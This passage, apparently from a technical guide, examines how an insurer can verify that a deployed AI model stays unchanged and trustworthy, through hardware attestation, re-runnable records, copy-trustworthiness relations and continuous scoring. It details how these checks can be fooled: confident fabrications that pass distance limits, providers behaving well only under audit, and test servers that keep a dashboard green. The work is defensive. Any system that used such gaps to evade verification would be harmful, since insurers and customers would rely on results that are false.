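### Hardware attestation

Hardware can provide more direct evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the server's operator cannot read or alter. When software starts there, the hardware computes a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes, and signs it with a key built into the chip. If the digest also covers the model's weights, the insurer can compare it with the one the assessor recorded in November without seeing the weights.

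Recent NVIDIA processors support this. Cai and colleagues measured how much it slows a small Llama model on one H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, total throughput fell by 2.9 percent and the wait for the first token rose by 16 percent. With a single request, throughput fell by 15 percent. The slowdown may be different for large models that run on many chips.

A matching digest is strong evidence that the same code and weights are running, provided that the chip's manufacturer is trustworthy and customers' messages go to the protected area. It doesn't show that the answers are right. Checking for an exact match can also be less useful than it sounds, because a harmless security patch changes the digest, while a missing policy amendment doesn't change it unless the measurement covers the documents.

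The main obstacle is that the model's provider has to take part. The builder could attest its own search and filters, but only the developer or its cloud host can attest a commercial model. If neither did, the assistant would resemble the ventilator described earlier, in which the main board could prove its identity but the sensors could not.

### Records that others can re-run

A provider can also commit to a record before it knows whether anyone will check it. It publishes or hands over a digest of the model or output, so it can't later substitute a different file unnoticed. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a digest of its model and returns another with each answer, covering the model's internal scores at each choice. Because the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for proof only after receiving an answer, the provider can't limit its good behaviour to audits.

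Checking such a record by repeating the calculation is difficult because the same model, with the same input and random seed, can give different outputs on different processors due to small rounding differences (*Hawkeye*, 2026). *EigenAI* (2026) fixes the processor type and software so that a disputed answer can be repeated exactly. *DiFR* (2025) instead compares each token with a trusted copy's calculation and allows for ordinary numerical noise. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer. The proof would cover hidden prompts and injected content without revealing the weights.

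All of these concern the model's own calculation, whereas the insurer's assistant also searches documents and calls tools. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI*, proposes a protocol for the whole workflow:

1. At each stage, the operator computes digests of the input, the output and the context, meaning anything else the result depended on, such as the model version or a tool's response.
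2. A further digest fixes the rules for a later check: how to measure the distance between two outputs, the largest acceptable distance, the software environment, and how long the operator must keep the files.
3. The operator records the digests on a public blockchain, where nobody can alter them.
4. Anyone who doubts a result fetches the files, checks them against the digests and runs the stage again k times.
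5. The challenger measures the distance from the recorded output to each new one, and accepts the record if the median is within the limit. If the operator fails to supply a file, the verdict is "unavailable".

The median prevents one unusual run from deciding the result. In symbols, with y for the recorded output, y₁ to yₖ for the new ones, d for distance and τ for the limit, the challenger accepts if:

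median of d(y, y₁), …, d(y, yₖ) ≤ τ

Alimoğlu tested the protocol on a small workflow in which a Claude model answered general knowledge questions. The distance measure converts each answer to a list of numbers that reflects its subject and wording, then compares the lists. Alimoğlu chose a distance limit of 0.608 using one set of questions and tested it on another. With this limit, the protocol accepted 44 of 45 honest repeats and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of divergent answers.

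The divergent answers were easy to detect because they came from different questions. When a dishonest operator recorded a confident falsehood about the question that was asked, 27 of 29 fabrications passed with five re-runs, compared with 26 with one. More re-runs make the estimate of the median distance more precise, but they don't change the distance itself. The typical fabrication was 0.240 from the honest answers, far below the limit. One that reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles was 0.115 away.

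This is close to the worst possible weakness for the insurer, because "your policy covers the floor" and "your policy does not cover the floor" have the same subject and nearly the same words.

Alimoğlu also tried a limit that adapts to each question. The challenger measures the distances between the new runs and calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ. The recorded output passes only if its median distance is at most μ + σ. If the stage gives almost the same answer every time, the limit becomes very tight. With five runs, this rule caught 19 of the 29 fabrications and rejected none of the 15 honest records. The best fixed limit that also rejected no honest records caught nine. With three runs, too few to estimate the variation reliably, the adaptive limit rejected three of the 15 honest records. The adaptive limit still accepted the reversed battles, and the published protocol does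 not yet use it.

A stricter measure may help more. Alimoğlu correctly argues that an attacker can target any measure a challenger can compute, but this matters less if the measure tests what the customer needs. A program could extract whether the assistant answered "covered", "not covered" or "it depends", and require the re-runs to give the same answer. To pass, a dishonest builder would have to reach the same decision as the genuine assistant, which removes much of the harm even if another model wrote the reply.

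A successful challenge still wouldn't prove that the decision is correct. If the search misses the thirty-day amendment every time, every re-run will repeat the false promise. A successful challenge also wouldn't prove that the recorded stage produced the output. The protocol assumes that the operator fixed the rules before seeing the result, but doesn't enforce this.

The check also has practical difficulties. In an early trial, the software had picked up settings from the machine it ran on, and two honest answers to the same question came out 0.95 apart. Recording a digest took 11 to 18 seconds, although the customer doesn't have to wait for it. The files would contain customers' messages and policies, so only the insurer or an auditor bound to confidentiality should be able to fetch them. With so few parties involved, the builder could send each digest to the insurer immediately, which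 would provide most of the blockchain's benefit.

The table compares what the checks would reveal about four changes to the assistant.

| Change | Comparing outputs | Attestation | Records and re-runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer compresses the model | Perhaps, with enough replies | Yes, if the developer attests the model | Only if answers move beyond the limit |
| Builder rewords an instruction | Perhaps | Yes, if the digest covers instructions | Yes, if the recorded context includes them |
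| Document store loses an amendment | Only on questions that need it | Only if the digest covers documents | Yes, if the context identifies the document version |
| Reviewer approves drafts unread | Only if test questions reach the reviewer | No | No, because nobody can re-run a person's attention |

### Which changes call for a new assessment

If every change required a complete assessment, the builder would delay useful fixes or stop reporting them. A reasonable rule is to retest the changed part, then every part that receives its output, and finally the answers customers get. This extends the earlier advice about changes to the search. The rule might look like this for the assistant.

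| Change | What to retest | Extent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different model, or fine-tuning | Every property of the whole assistant | Full |
| Compressed version of the same model | Final answers for each customer group; resistance to attacks | Partial |
| Reworded instructions | Final answers, unnecessary refusals, attacks | Partial |
| New search method or policy wordings | Search, then the model and checker on the new search results | Partial |
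| New checker, or a different cut-off | Share of wrong drafts stopped; reviewers' workload | Partial |
| New tool | Security and privacy; everything if it can make payments or alter records | Partial or full |
| New language, kind of policy or purpose | Every property | Full |
| Alarm with no known cause | A fixed set of questions; everything if the results are worse | Partial at first |

Some reassessment should also follow a calendar, since customers' questions can change while the software stays the same.

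The fixed set of questions can only be a first check. If the rate of false promises rises to 2 percent, a run of 100 questions has an 87 percent chance of producing at least one. But at the permitted rate of 0.5 percent, the chance is still 39 percent. One false promise should therefore lead to a larger test before anyone concludes that the assistant has become worse.

### Copies of copies

Builders will often argue that a new version needs little testing because it behaves like the old one. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, analyse this kind of argument in formal logic. They call a system a copy of another if it has a different learning algorithm or different training data but does the same job. For a given input, each system assigns probabilities to a list of possible outcomes, some of which the user considers relevant.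 They define four relations:

- A copy is Justifiably Trustworthy if it gives every outcome the same probability as the original.
- It is Equally Trustworthy if it does so for the relevant outcomes.
- It is Weakly Trustworthy if it gives each relevant outcome at least the original's probability, and both systems have the same possible outcomes.
- It is Almost Trustworthy if it meets the condition on relevant outcomes but the possible outcomes may differ.

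The weaker relations are meant for cases where caution is acceptable. For example, a diagnostic program that slightly overestimates the probability of serious hepatitis may be good enough for recommending further tests.

Each relation also holds between the original and later copies in a chain, but only for the outcomes that are relevant at every step. If one release preserves the probabilities of five outcomes and the next preserves those of only three of them, the guarantee covers those three. Combining different relations never guarantees a stronger one. Ceragioli and Primiero also prove that two identical originals can each have an endless series of Weakly Trustworthy copies that never match again.

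Suppose two insurers start with identical assistants that pass some questions to staff. Over successive releases, one insurer's assistant passes on 10, 15, 30 and then 60 percent of questions. Each release is at least as cautious as the last, even as the assistant becomes nearly useless. The other insurer's assistant might have reached only 12 percent. A test of one would then be poor evidence about the other, despite their common origin.

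The theory covers exact probabilities from systems such as credit scorers, not free text from language models. In practice, a builder can only show that two versions differ by less than some margin, and these margins add up over successive releases. If the insurer accepts any release whose accuracy is within two points of the previous one, accuracy could fall by ten points over five releases. The builder should therefore compare each release with the last fully assessed configuration.

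### A continuously updated verdict

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, propose automating reassessment the way companies already monitor their cybersecurity. An organisation starts with a claim, such as "this assistant protects personal data", and divides it into objectives, risks and tests. Each test produces a stream of results marked success or failure. The framework calculates each test's success rate, combines the rates using weights, and compares the total at each level with a threshold. The process runs on a schedule or after an event such as a new release. The framework combines the results for claims into a verdict on each system, and the results for systems into a verdict on the organisation, which the organisation can share with regulators. The monitoring metrics described earlier could supply some of the test results.

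Lupo and colleagues reviewed 13 frameworks for auditing AI, selected from nearly 21,000 search records. They graded each framework from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit, where level 4 means ready for continuous assurance. None reached level 4 in all three areas. The widely used risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, got 0 for audit because it does not define how to turn measurements into a verdict.

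TAIP got 4 in all three, but Lupo and colleagues designed both the framework and the benchmark. They acknowledge the risk of bias and point to strict rules about evidence. Even with those rules, the main problem is that the benchmark gives high scores for the features TAIP was built to have. The review is better evidence that older frameworks lack automation than that TAIP produces good verdicts.

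Their worked example shows why the distinction matters. A fictitious firm with 2,000 staff uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent called PolicyHelper. Four tests of data protection give a weighted score of 0.85, above the threshold of 0.80. Three tests of resistance to misuse give 0.77, which fails, mainly because automated attacks succeeded in three out of ten attempts. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the overall score is:

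0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77 ≈ 0.818

The board's threshold is 0.80, so the system passes as "Green with Exceptions". Lupo and colleagues recognise that averages can hide failures, and their framework keeps the failed branch visible and requires someone to fix it. Still, a rule requiring every branch to pass would have rejected the system. The framework's description is also ambiguous. In one place, each branch sends up its success or failure, and in another, its score. If the failed branch counted as zero, the total would be 0.60 and the system would fail.

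Reducing evidence to success or failure also discards uncertainty. If testers made only ten attacks, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent. With the other scores fixed, the overall score could then lie between 0.75 and 0.86, which could put it above or below the threshold. An insurer that adopts this approach should keep the number of tests and the range with each score when combining scores.

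TAIP also doesn't check the integrity of the test results, and leaves that to the systems that produce them. If the builder of the insurer's assistant supplies results from a test server, the insurer's dashboard could stay green while customers use a different version. The insurer would need each result to include the configuration's digest, and some of the tests to run through the page that customers use.
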